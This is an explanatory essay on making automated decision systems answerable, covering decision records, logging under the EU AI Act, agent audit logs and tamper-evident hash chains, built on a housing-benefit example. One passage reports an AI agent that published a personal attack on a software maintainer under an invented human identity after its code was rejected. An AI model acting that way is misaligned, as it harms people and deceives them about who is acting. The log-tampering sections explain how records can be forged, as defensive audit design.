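# Making AI Decision Systems Answerable: Records, Appeals, Handoffs and Human Skill

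## What makes an automated decision answerable

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions or takes actions that people used to handle. Such systems screen job applicants, score borrowers, process insurance claims, fly aircraft and steer cars. The newest kind, the AI agent, carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. When a system gets something wrong, people have to find out what it did, contest it, correct it, and perhaps do the work by hand in the meantime. Whether they can depends largely on what the system's builders and owners set up beforehand.

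Suppose a city office decides 100,000 applications for housing benefit a year. Its software refuses 20,000 of them, including 1,000 from people who were entitled to the money. Twenty caseworkers remain from the larger staff that once decided every claim by hand. The wrongful refusals are 1% of all applications but 5% of refusals, so a caseworker who reads refusals at random will find about nineteen correct ones for every wrong one, and nobody in the office knows in advance which are wrong. Working 1,600 hours a year each, the caseworkers could spend about 19 minutes on every application, or a little over an hour and a half on every refusal if they reviewed only those.

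Each refusal involves five parties. The developer is the company that built the software, and the deployer is the city, which uses it to make decisions. The operator is the caseworker who works with it day to day (in other settings, a pilot, driver or clinician). The affected person is the applicant. The regulator is the public body with legal power to inspect the system and penalise anyone who breaks the rules. Real cases are often more complicated. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes systems that exist only because several organisations, linked by flows of data, work together. The city's supplier may itself rent a model from a larger firm that doesn't know the city is involved.

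### Answering to somebody

In ordinary speech, "accountable" can mean almost anything good about an institution. Among scholars, the meaning also varies widely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Much of the work on algorithms uses a narrow definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the housing office, the city is the actor, and the forum might be a court, an ombudsman, the elected council or a journalist.

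The definition is useful mainly for separating accountability from transparency, consultation and control. A city that posts its refusal statistics online has been transparent, but it has not yet answered to anyone, because no particular forum has to read the figures or ask about them. A public consultation before launch doesn't count either, since accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. A mayor's order to switch the software off is control rather than accountability, because the mayor can give it without hearing an explanation.

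Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never used, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people their money back. Kun (2025) states more bluntly in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun also adds a step that most accounts leave out, updating the system after the forum has judged it, since the purpose is to improve future conduct.

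A refused applicant probably cares less about sanctions than either of them, because she wants the benefit. Cranefield and Oren draw on work about public services that distinguishes four remedies: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, compensating for the harm, and guaranteeing that it won't happen again. Correction matters most to her, and perhaps compensation too if she lost her flat while waiting. The guarantee matters more to the other 999 people, because some of them will never complain and will be helped only if the city looks for whatever caused her refusal.

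The actor who answers for an automated decision has to be a person or an organisation, since it can't sensibly be the software. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *No One to Blame* that nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse, so an accountability process aimed at one has nothing to act on. Cranefield and Oren propose software agents that can give accounts of themselves and demand them from others, but only as a research agenda. The difficulty with holding people and organisations to account is that so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways round it. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to what they did.

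The applicant should be able to complain about the organisation without first having to find out which engineer set which threshold. For punishing individuals, Bovens thinks the proportionate approach is the most morally adequate. It is also the most demanding, because it works only if someone can reconstruct who did what.

### Four mechanisms that lean on each other

"Accountability surface" is a handy but loose label for the points at which an outsider can inspect, challenge or take over an automated system. The term is not established, and *Accountability surface*, a page on a personal website, uses it differently, for a way of distinguishing authorship, authority, policy and proof.

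Four mechanisms matter most in making an automated decision answerable. A decision record stores the inputs to one decision, the model version, the policy version (the rules and thresholds then in force), the output, and whatever people did about it. An appeal lets the affected person challenge the decision and have it changed. A handoff transfers the task to a person when the automation stops or reaches its limits. Practice keeps people able to do a task that the software usually does for them.

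A city that buys these separately could easily end up with only one or two of them. Suppose the applicant appeals, saying that the software counted income she never had. If the office kept no record, the reviewer has nothing to check her claim against and can only run her details through today's system, which may have changed since the decision. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) treats record-keeping as the source of the information that oversight, investigation, contestation and redress all draw on.

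Even with a perfect record of the decision, a reviewer who has lost the skill to check it will probably let the refusal stand. The reviewer has formal authority and can see which figure the software used, but after three years without working through a claim by hand, no longer remembers which kinds of income the rules exclude.

A handoff to caseworkers requires both records and skill. If the software fails one morning, roughly 400 new applications will arrive that day, or twenty for each caseworker, assuming 250 working days a year. The caseworkers will need records showing which older claims were half-finished and why, and the skill to decide claims themselves. Successful appeals also reveal errors that the office didn't know about, and old cases with known answers make good practice material.

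The most common shortcut is to keep a person in the process in name only. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how reviewers keep the same formal duty as volume grows but have less time and attention for each case. Its example is a claim-review system at the American health insurer Cigna, which reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that pace, a single caseworker could sign off on all 20,000 of the city's refusals in under seven hours.

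Some of this is becoming a legal requirement. The EU AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight, among other things, for "high-risk" systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The duties for stand-alone systems had been due to apply in August 2026, and the law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards. High-risk systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Until then, whether a city with such a system keeps good records and offers workable appeals will depend largely on other laws and the city's own choice.

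### When nobody decided

Blame for an automated decision can go astray in two opposite directions. It can vanish, or it can land on the wrong person.

In a 2025 Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense*, Dan Davies, a former banking regulator who wrote *The Unaccountability Machine*, defines an accountability sink as an arrangement that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". Such an arrangement can exist without a computer or an office. *Accountability sinks*, an essay cross-posted from the blog 250bpm, imagines a couple who end their quarrels over the dishes by taking alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it isn't their turn.

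The housing office could create a much larger accountability sink without anyone intending it. The caseworker tells the applicant that the system refused her, the city's managers say they bought a certified product, and the developer says the city chose the threshold, and all three may be telling the truth.

Davies set out to write a book about how terrible all this was, then partly changed his mind. A modern economy cannot run on personal decisions alone, and people rightly want rules to replace individual judgement in some cases. A judge who follows the written law hands responsibility to a text, and most defendants would prefer that to a ruling that depends on the judge's mood. Davies objects to systems in which the people at the bottom have no way to reach those who decide about them. That seems the right place to draw the line for benefits too. A fixed rule that refuses people is tolerable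 if someone with the power to change the rule hears about its mistakes. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes a test from the book, that you can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as you are able to change it.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for such conditions in a recent case. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. An OpenClaw agent had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It used an invented human identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who had set it running. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Using three public sources, the researchers detected 17 of their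 20 conditions.

Their larger thesis is that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", meaning that no effort succeeds while the arrangement persists. They accept that arrangements can change. They also find that the conditions reinforce one another. Having more organisations in the chain makes a decision harder to trace and, separately, gives each organisation someone else to blame. A city is much better placed than the matplotlib maintainer was, since everyone knows who runs the benefits office. It can use its contract with the developer to settle who answers for what before it sends out the first refusal.

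### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite error is to blame a person for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Because the person takes the blame, the technology still appears sound.

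Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators, facing many alarms, believed there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made things much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also let a known problem with clogging continue for weeks. Within a fortnight, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the equipment was good enough and that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

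The same thing happened faster in 2018, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and the local police chief soon said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Elish objects that attention to the driver hid other people who had at least as much control over what the car did, though she does not argue that the driver did nothing wrong.

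Not every failure produces a crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and blame went to the manufacturer. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered when one had, so the technicians could learn of an overdose only from patients who reported pain. Investigators had also traced the fault by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a publicised accident, and around operators who could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. A handful of cases, read largely through American press coverage, can't show how common the pattern is, but they do show that official inquiries can follow it too.

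Some of the pressure to blame the person using a system comes from how organisations think about safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents often happen when every component works as intended, because the danger lies in how the parts interact. In such cases, an inquiry that looks for a broken part will find that the software met its specification and blame the person using it. The paper also argues that many current approaches to AI safety make front-line developers and users responsible for spotting and controlling risk.

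A caseworker who confirms refusals is an obvious candidate. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that takes a drone operator as its example, sets two conditions for holding an overseer morally responsible: the overseer must understand why the failure happened and how to prevent it, and must have caused or contributed to it. Someone who sees a score and a "confirm" button fails the first condition outright and arguably most of the second. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility, meaning a formal duty without the authority to intervene. (Only six passages in their material support the category, so it is better treated as a useful name than as a measured finding.)

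Supporting overseers by limiting their options can make them less answerable for the result. *Don't blame me* describes how barring a drone operator from the most dangerous options makes flights safer but weakens the link between the operator's choices and the result, until in the extreme case the operator is there only to be blamed. The housing office faces the same trade-off. If it lets caseworkers overturn the software freely, some will overturn correct refusals. If it forbids them to depart from the score, its decisions will probably be more consistent, but it can no longer fairly ask a caseworker to answer for one. The managers who imposed the limit will have to answer instead.

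## What to record about each decision

Managers who forbid caseworkers to overturn the software have to answer for its mistakes, but only if someone can show, months later, that they imposed the limit. Staff in an office that decides 400 applications a day won't remember any one of them by then, so the office has to record the facts as it makes each decision. It also has to choose beforehand which facts to record, most easily by thinking of the questions people will ask.

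In this example, a woman rents a flat for €780 a month. On Tuesday 3 March 2026, the software proposed refusing her application and a caseworker confirmed the refusal. She says the office counted wages she never earned. The table shows a full record of her case. Beside each field is a question that nobody could answer reliably without that field.

| Field | What the office stored | Question that depends on it |
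|---|---|---|
| Identifier | HB-2026-016931 | Which of her applications does the letter concern? |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07, Central European Time | Had her latest payslip arrived by then? |
| Input snapshot | Two-person household; rent €780; savings €1,200; monthly income €1,490 | What income did the software count? |
| Sources | Form: household, rent, savings. Payslip: €850 of income. National wage register: €640 of income, matched on name and date of birth | Where did the other €640 come from? |
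| Model version | Eligibility model 4.2; document reader 2.0 | Which other applicants did the same model score? |
| Configuration | Settings file 31; document-reader prompt 9 | What instructions did the document reader have about income? |
| Policy version | Policy 12: benefit rules for 2026; refuse below a score of 45 | Would the office have approved her a day earlier? |
| Output and score | 43 out of 100; proposal: refuse, income too high | How close was she to approval? |
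| Human action and reason | Caseworker 14 opened the case at 11:05:10 and confirmed at 11:05:52; reason: "income too high" | Did anyone check the income first? |
| Notice sent | Letter template 5, posted 4 March; reason: "income too high"; appeal instructions enclosed | Could she have known which figure to dispute? |

The input snapshot has to be a copy. If the office stores only a link to the wage register, and the register's staff correct the entry in April, a reviewer who follows the link in May will find an income of €850 and won't see why the office refused the claim. Recording the sources is just as important. The €640 belonged to another woman with the same name and birthday. A reviewer couldn't guess that from the total, but one who sees how the office matched the register entry will know where to look for the error.

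A version number is useful only if an engineer can use it to find out how the developer made the model. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* therefore ties each model to identifiers for the datasets used to make it and for the run that produced it. Configuration covers whatever changes the system's behaviour while the model stays the same. The office's document reader is a language model, and its prompt (the written instructions it receives) lists what to count as income. If someone changes "wages" to "money received" in the prompt, the document reader may count a loan from a relative as income, although it is still version 2.0.

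Software can time the caseworker's clicks, but the caseworker has to supply the reason. Chappidi and colleagues call the first a passive measure and the second an active one. In this record, the reason only repeats the software's output. A reviewer would have learned far more from "Payslip agrees, register entry not opened". The office needs to log confirmations as well as reversals. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell a refusal that a caseworker studied for half an hour from one that nobody read.

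An office that logs only the letters it sends will have no entry for an applicant who was never sent one and so never learned that she could appeal. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on AI logs, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur, which would cover the unsent letter.

All this needs little storage. If each application produces 10 kilobytes of text, 1 megabyte of scanned documents and a 100-kilobyte letter, 100,000 applications a year would take up about 111 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. That total includes the 80,000 approvals, which the office should keep because a refused applicant may ask why someone with the same score got the money.

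### A threshold that moved overnight

On Monday 2 March, the office refused applicants who scored below 40. That night, a manager raised the cutoff to 45. The developer changed nothing, so model 4.2 would have given any application the same score on Tuesday as on Monday. About 20 applications a day score between 40 and 44, so refusals rose from 80 a day to 100. The woman who scored 43 was one of the extra 20. A day earlier, she would have got the benefit, even with the other woman's wages on her file.

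Suppose the records held the model version but no policy version, and someone noticed the increase after ten working days. The model had not changed, so an investigator would probably suspect the applicants, or a gradual change in their circumstances. Anyone who knew about the new line could still list the affected cases from their dates and scores, but only if the manager had left a dated note of the change. With the policy version in every record, a clerk can search for policy 12 and scores from 40 to 44 and get all 200 names in a few seconds.

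Suppose instead that the line had stayed at 40 and the developer had supplied version 4.3 of the model, which scored everyone five points lower. The same 20 people a day would have received the same letter, but the developer would have had to explain the scores, and the city would have had to explain why it accepted the update without noticing the change. If the record keeps the two versions apart, a court or an ombudsman can see whom to ask.

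A single "system version" number could identify the model, configuration and policy behind a decision if each number were linked to a list of them. But a manager may be able to change a threshold on a settings screen without a software release, and the version number would then stay the same.

Many of the 200 files, apart from the woman's, may contain no error. Whether the city should have moved the line is a policy question, and the city can consider it only if it knows that it moved the line.

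### What the EU AI Act requires

Software that decides who gets housing benefit would normally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) stresses that "automatic" rules out relying on manually written documents, and that "lifetime" means until the owner retires the system, across all releases. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider (the Act's word for the developer) monitor the system after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use.

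For most systems, the Act does not specify which fields to log. The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Logs for these systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires them to hold.

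Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the supplier runs the software on its own servers, the city may have no logs to keep, which is a good reason for the contract to give it a right to copies. The six-month minimum is also short for benefits decisions. If the city kept logs only that long, it could delete the record of the March refusal in September, and the woman might not learn of the mistaken wages until her landlord took her to court in the winter. A period that suits the purpose of a benefits system should arguably last at least as long as people can challenge its decisions.

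A larger gap is that the definition of traceability leaves out the applicant. CEN interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. On 3 March, the model ran exactly as the developer had sold it. If the developer had designed the threshold to be adjustable, moving it was probably not a "substantial modification" either, since that term covers changes that the provider's original assessment did not foresee. A city could keep logs that meet the definition and still be unable to tell the applicant that it had moved the threshold.

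AESIA's *Guia de registros* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, comes closer to the record in the table. It lists 19 things that a log commonly contains, including a unique identifier, the source of the input data, and the model with its version and configuration. The guide's worked example, on software for promoting employees, adds who took each action, what the employer decided and why. A threshold might count as configuration, but the list has no separate entry for the policy version, so an office that records only what is listed could still miss the overnight change.

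### What the draft standards add

Two standards should eventually fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international specification for AI logs, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft from CEN that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one links it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites a European standard of this kind in its Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement.

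ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went out for voting in November 2025, lists five parts of a log entry, which are a timestamp, the source of the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity label. It groups the events that trigger an entry under three headings. The first, ordinary operation, includes user requests and their outcomes, software errors and unusual inputs. The second, automated monitoring, covers checks for attacks, unwanted bias, inputs unlike those the system was built for, and model drift. The third, human oversight, covers what people do to the system.

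Several of these triggers would have missed the overnight change. Drift monitoring would have found nothing, because the scores had not changed. The draft has no specific trigger for a threshold change, though one could come under human oversight. A city that adopts the standard should add one.

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the contents clause deals largely with errors: the code and severity, the operation that failed, any retries, who received a warning and how the system recovered. These details help an engineer investigate a crash, but nothing crashed when the office refused the woman. A wrongful refusal does fit the draft's definition of an error, a gap between the computed value and the correct one, but the software cannot detect that gap.

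The draft calls for logs to be backed up, and to be kept long-term only where law or regulation requires it. The organisation has to set rules for who can read, write and delete logs. Outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission, can keep them secure, and can delete them once they no longer need them.

The most useful part of CEN's draft may be its requirement that developers explain in writing how they chose the events to log, how accurate the timestamps are, and what the system does when its log runs out of space. When the log is full, a benefits office's software could go on refusing people without a record, or it could hold back every refusal until logging works again. The second seems clearly better. The drafters also admit that nobody can know everything worth logging until a system is running, so the draft has a clause on reassessing the choice of events. After the first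 complaint about mistaken wages, for instance, the office might start to record how it matches people to register entries.

Neither standard had clearly been published by early December 2026. In June, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. Six months later, the tracking site StandICT still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which suggests that the standard has been published or soon will be. But the page describes the German version as a final draft. The forecast date for prEN 18229-1 is 30 May 2027, about six months before the Act's duties begin for systems like the city's. Anyone building a log before then is working from drafts. Older descriptions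 of prEN 18229-1 can also be misleading, because human oversight is now covered in a separate draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

### When the system is an agent

An AI agent makes many small decisions before it reaches a large one. Suppose the city replaces its fixed link to the wage register with an agent that gathers the evidence itself. The agent looks the woman up by national identity number, and the search times out. It tries again with her name and date of birth, and gets the other woman's wages. The record in the table would show the weaker match but not why the office used it. To find out why, a reviewer needs a log of the agent's tool calls (its requests to other software), including the details of each request and the result.

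Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include such logs under "auditability", one of ten principles for managing agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document. Under this principle, authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. Developers should record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it, although a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it decided.

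The record should list the agent's permissions separately, giving the scope of each, its expiry time and the person or office that granted it. Under a related principle, traceable identity, the Consensus calls for enough information to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. If the agent could read the whole wage register when it needed only one person's entry, its permissions were too broad, and a reviewer who sees only the searches might never notice.

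Delegation makes it harder to keep a complete record of a decision. The city's agent might send a foreign payslip for translation to a second agent, run by another company. Each company logs its own part, and nobody will be able to join the logs later unless the city's agent sends the case number, HB-2026-016931, with the payslip. The Consensus makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that hands out work among the agents, responsible for keeping the logs coherent. For the city, that may well be the supplier, so this responsibility also belongs in the contract. Some agents exist for only a few minutes, so an agent's name in the log is useless later unless the entry also records its model, instructions and permissions.

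The Consensus also describes a simpler record for users, which OpenAI calls an action ledger. A caseworker could use it to review what the agent had done without approving every step as it happened. The full log needs tighter protection because, as Google warns in its guidance, logs can contain sensitive details and become a target for attackers. In the March case, for example, the log of the failed search now holds the wages of a woman who never applied for anything.

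It is less clear than the Consensus suggests how much of this official rules require. The Consensus describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs, but Help Net Security points out that it does not require tamper-proof ones. The Consensus's examples of auditability are mostly companies' frameworks and products. They are good evidence of what developers think is worth logging, but much weaker evidence that an investigator could use the logs to work out what went wrong.

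### Recording the office as well as the software

A common mistake is to log the model thoroughly but record little else about the decision. The office might have every score, while the letters are in the postal system, the caseworkers' notes are in another database and the reason for the new threshold is in somebody's email. ISO/IEC's draft requires logs to connect related events, but only where that is technically feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk.

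Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records from a system, which describe how it ran, and records about it, which describe how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. The threshold needs both kinds. "Policy 12" in the decision record is a record from the system, and is useless without a document explaining who approved policy 12, what they hoped it would do, and whether anyone estimated how many more refusals it would cause. If nobody made an estimate, the file should show that.

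They connect this wider view with two lines of research from 2021, Kroll's on traceability and Cobbe, Lee and Singh's on reviewability, which both cover the whole process. Other proposals, such as "datasheets" for training data and "model cards" that set out a model's key details, document one part of it. They also adopt Cobbe, Lee and Singh's four tests for a record. It should be accurate, relevant and comprehensible to the people who will use it, and proportionate to the transparency they need.

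The record in the table does well on the first two tests. It does badly on comprehensibility if the reader is the applicant, who cannot do much with "43 out of 100" or "settings file 31". She needs to know that the office counted €640 a month from an employer she may never have worked for. The office can tell her this from the record, but not from the score alone.

### Privacy and how long to keep records

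Proportionality is the hardest of the four tests, because every field that helps a reviewer also gives the city more information about somebody. One of AESIA's worked examples is a facial recognition system for clocking in at work. Its log, which is meant to guard against discrimination, includes an image of each face analysed, with the time and place. An employer who followed the example would build up a daily photographic record of its staff.

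The office could keep the full record until the period for appeals and court cases has ended, then delete the scans and the name, round the sums of money, and keep the versions, score and outcome. This is a better compromise than just removing names at the start, because an applicant cannot challenge a record that the office can no longer connect with her, and the rent, household size and date may be enough for someone to recognise her. After the deletion, the office could still count how many people the March threshold affected, but it could no longer write to them.

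CEN's draft would lengthen that first period where a dangerous situation could cause irreversible harm. Developers would then have to provide for keeping the logs until people can identify the harm and trace it to its cause. Losing a flat is at least hard to reverse. Collecting less at the start also helps, because the office rarely needs a whole bank statement when the software used only one line.

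The caseworkers have a privacy interest too. Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for how organisations reshape work in order to record it, with unplanned side effects. They surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting such record-keeping. The 42 seconds in the March record are useful because they suggest that nobody checked the income. But if managers start to rank caseworkers by how long they keep each file open, caseworkers will soon learn to leave files open while they do something else, and the timings will become meaningless. The city would do better to keep the timings out of staff appraisals and use them to find refusals that need a second look.

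## Keeping records tamper-evident and replayable

Suppose that in June, before anyone has complained about the March refusals, someone at the housing office changes the woman's score in the database from 43 to 38. The office would have refused a score of 38 under the old threshold too, so her file would no longer show that the overnight change caused her refusal. An administrator can often make such an edit without leaving a trace. The office can't stop everyone with administrator rights from editing files, but it can make sure that an outsider would notice. Engineers call a log with this property tamper-evident.

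### Chaining three decisions together

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record and the previous record's hash. SHA-256 takes too long to calculate by hand, so the table uses a toy function that adds the previous hash to the score, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. The woman's record is the second of three.

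| Record | Score | Number to square | Hash in the log | Hash if 43 becomes 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB-2026-016930 | 71 | 0 + 71 = 71 | 041 | 041 |
| HB-2026-016931 | 43 | 41 + 43 = 84 | 056 | 241 |
| HB-2026-016932 | 58 | 56 + 58 = 114 | 996 | 401 |

If the forger changes only the score, the log still holds the hash 056, but the altered record now hashes to 241, and a checking program will report the mismatch. Replacing 056 with 241 moves the mismatch to the third record, whose hash depended on 056. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later hash up to the end of the log.

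A computer can do that in seconds, so the chain protects the woman's record only if someone outside the forger's control has a copy of a later hash. If the office had emailed the hash 996 to the ombudsman that evening, the ombudsman could see in June that the log now shows 401 in the same place.

The chain can also cover managers' decisions. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a single log for technical events and for approvals, waivers and the reasons behind them. The new threshold would then have its own entry between Monday's last decision and Tuesday's first, and nobody could backdate it without breaking the chain. The researchers wrote a small working program to show that such a log is feasible, but report no measurements of it.

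### Proving one record among 100,000

Suppose the woman's lawyer wants to check her record against a hash that the ombudsman received at the end of the year. With a simple chain, the lawyer would have to recalculate every hash from her record onwards, which requires every later applicant's record too.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, is left. If the records are A, B, C and D, the office can prove that B is among them by supplying the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D. The lawyer hashes B, combines the result with A's hash and then with the hash for C and D, and checks that the final hash matches the root. This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds only one level. The city's 100,000 applications need 17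 levels, which can hold up to 131,072 records, so a proof takes 17 hashes of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes.

The lawyer sees other people's hashes but not their records. This doesn't fully protect privacy, because a hash doesn't hide data that has only a few possible values. Anyone who knew everything about a neighbour's application except the score could hash the record with each of the 101 possible scores and see which hash matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

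The random number also helps with deletion. The office plans to delete names and scans once the time for appeals and court cases has passed. If the chain were built directly on the full records, this would look like tampering. If the office hashes the personal details separately, it can delete them and their random number but keep the hash. The versions, score and outcome stay readable, and the rest of the log can still be verified.

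A root is of little use unless people know which log it came from and when. The office publishes a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of records and the time. It signs the tree head with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. The tree head includes the number of records because some programs fill an odd level of the tree by copying its last hash, so records A, B and C give the same root as A, B, C and C. Older logs made by NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for AI agents, have this weakness. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) explains in the October edition of *NovaFabric* that the software now rejects a log entry that gives a root without the size of its tree.

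A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the ombudsman holds the root for records A to D, and the office then adds E and F. The office supplies the combined hash of E and F, and the ombudsman combines it with the old root. The result should match the new root. If somebody had altered B in the meantime, it would not. For large logs, the proof is about as short as an inclusion proof.

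All this takes little computing time. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports building and signing a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro, and checking an inclusion proof in about 4 microseconds.

The office could still keep two logs, and show one to the ombudsman and the other to a court. Each log would pass every check if examined alone. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this and simpler kinds of tampering in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their prototype links an AI agent's actions in a hash chain, groups them into Merkle trees of 100 events each, and publishes a hash for each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. They tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Plain logging caught nothing. A hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions, but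 missed them at the last entry because no later entry could expose the change. Merkle trees caught the changes at the last entry too. Only the version that also published hashes outside the system detected a second log.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with every protection switched on, compared with 20 for plain logging. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary blockchain, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, at the fees and exchange rate the researchers assumed. A city probably doesn't need either blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is justified when the two sides of a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a neutral party to hold the hashes. The housing office could instead send each evening's signed tree head to the ombudsman and the city's auditor, who would only have to compare what they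 received.

### What an intact log does not prove

A record can be false from the start, and the March log would preserve another woman's €640 of wages as securely as the applicant's own rent. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that independent authorities sign the facts an AI agent relies on before it may take a high-risk action, but concedes that a signature shows only that the source signed, and that the fact may still be wrong. If the wage register had signed its entries, the signature on the €640 would have been valid, because the register had correctly recorded the other woman's wages. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's evaluation of September 2026, also titled *NovaFabric*, points out that whoever holds the signing key can deliberately sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. The housing office would do well to have another department hold the key.

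An intact log also doesn't show whether it is complete. If a caseworker refuses someone by letter without using the software, the refusal is never recorded and the log shows no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not try to guarantee completeness.

In the NovaFabric evaluation, an early build appeared to work, but its records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found this by listing in advance the types of event that each of ten test scenarios should produce. After two repairs, the records contained on average 65% of the expected types. The missing types included some that the software could not yet capture. The housing office could check its own log in a similar way by comparing the number of refusals recorded with the number of refusal letters that the post room sent.

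The end of the log is its weakest part. If somebody deletes the last 50 records from a chain, the remaining chain is still valid. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) therefore claims only that its hash chain detects changes to the entries it still has. Ojewale and colleagues write that checking the chain also confirms that nobody has cut the log short, but this is true only if the checker already has a later hash or a count of the records. With an evening tree head, the office could still lose or remove up to a day's work, about 400 records, without anyone outside being able to prove it.

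Receipts would narrow that gap. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, gives the caller a signed receipt containing the record's number and hash, which the caller can later use to challenge the operator to produce the matching record. The city could print such a receipt on each refusal letter, so that if the record vanished, the woman would still have evidence that it had existed.

### Storing the record before the letter goes out

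When a program saves a record, the computer often keeps it in memory briefly before writing it to disk. If the power fails in between, the record is lost, even though the software may already have acted on it. If the software has sent the refusal to a printing service, the woman will receive a letter about a decision the office has no record of making.

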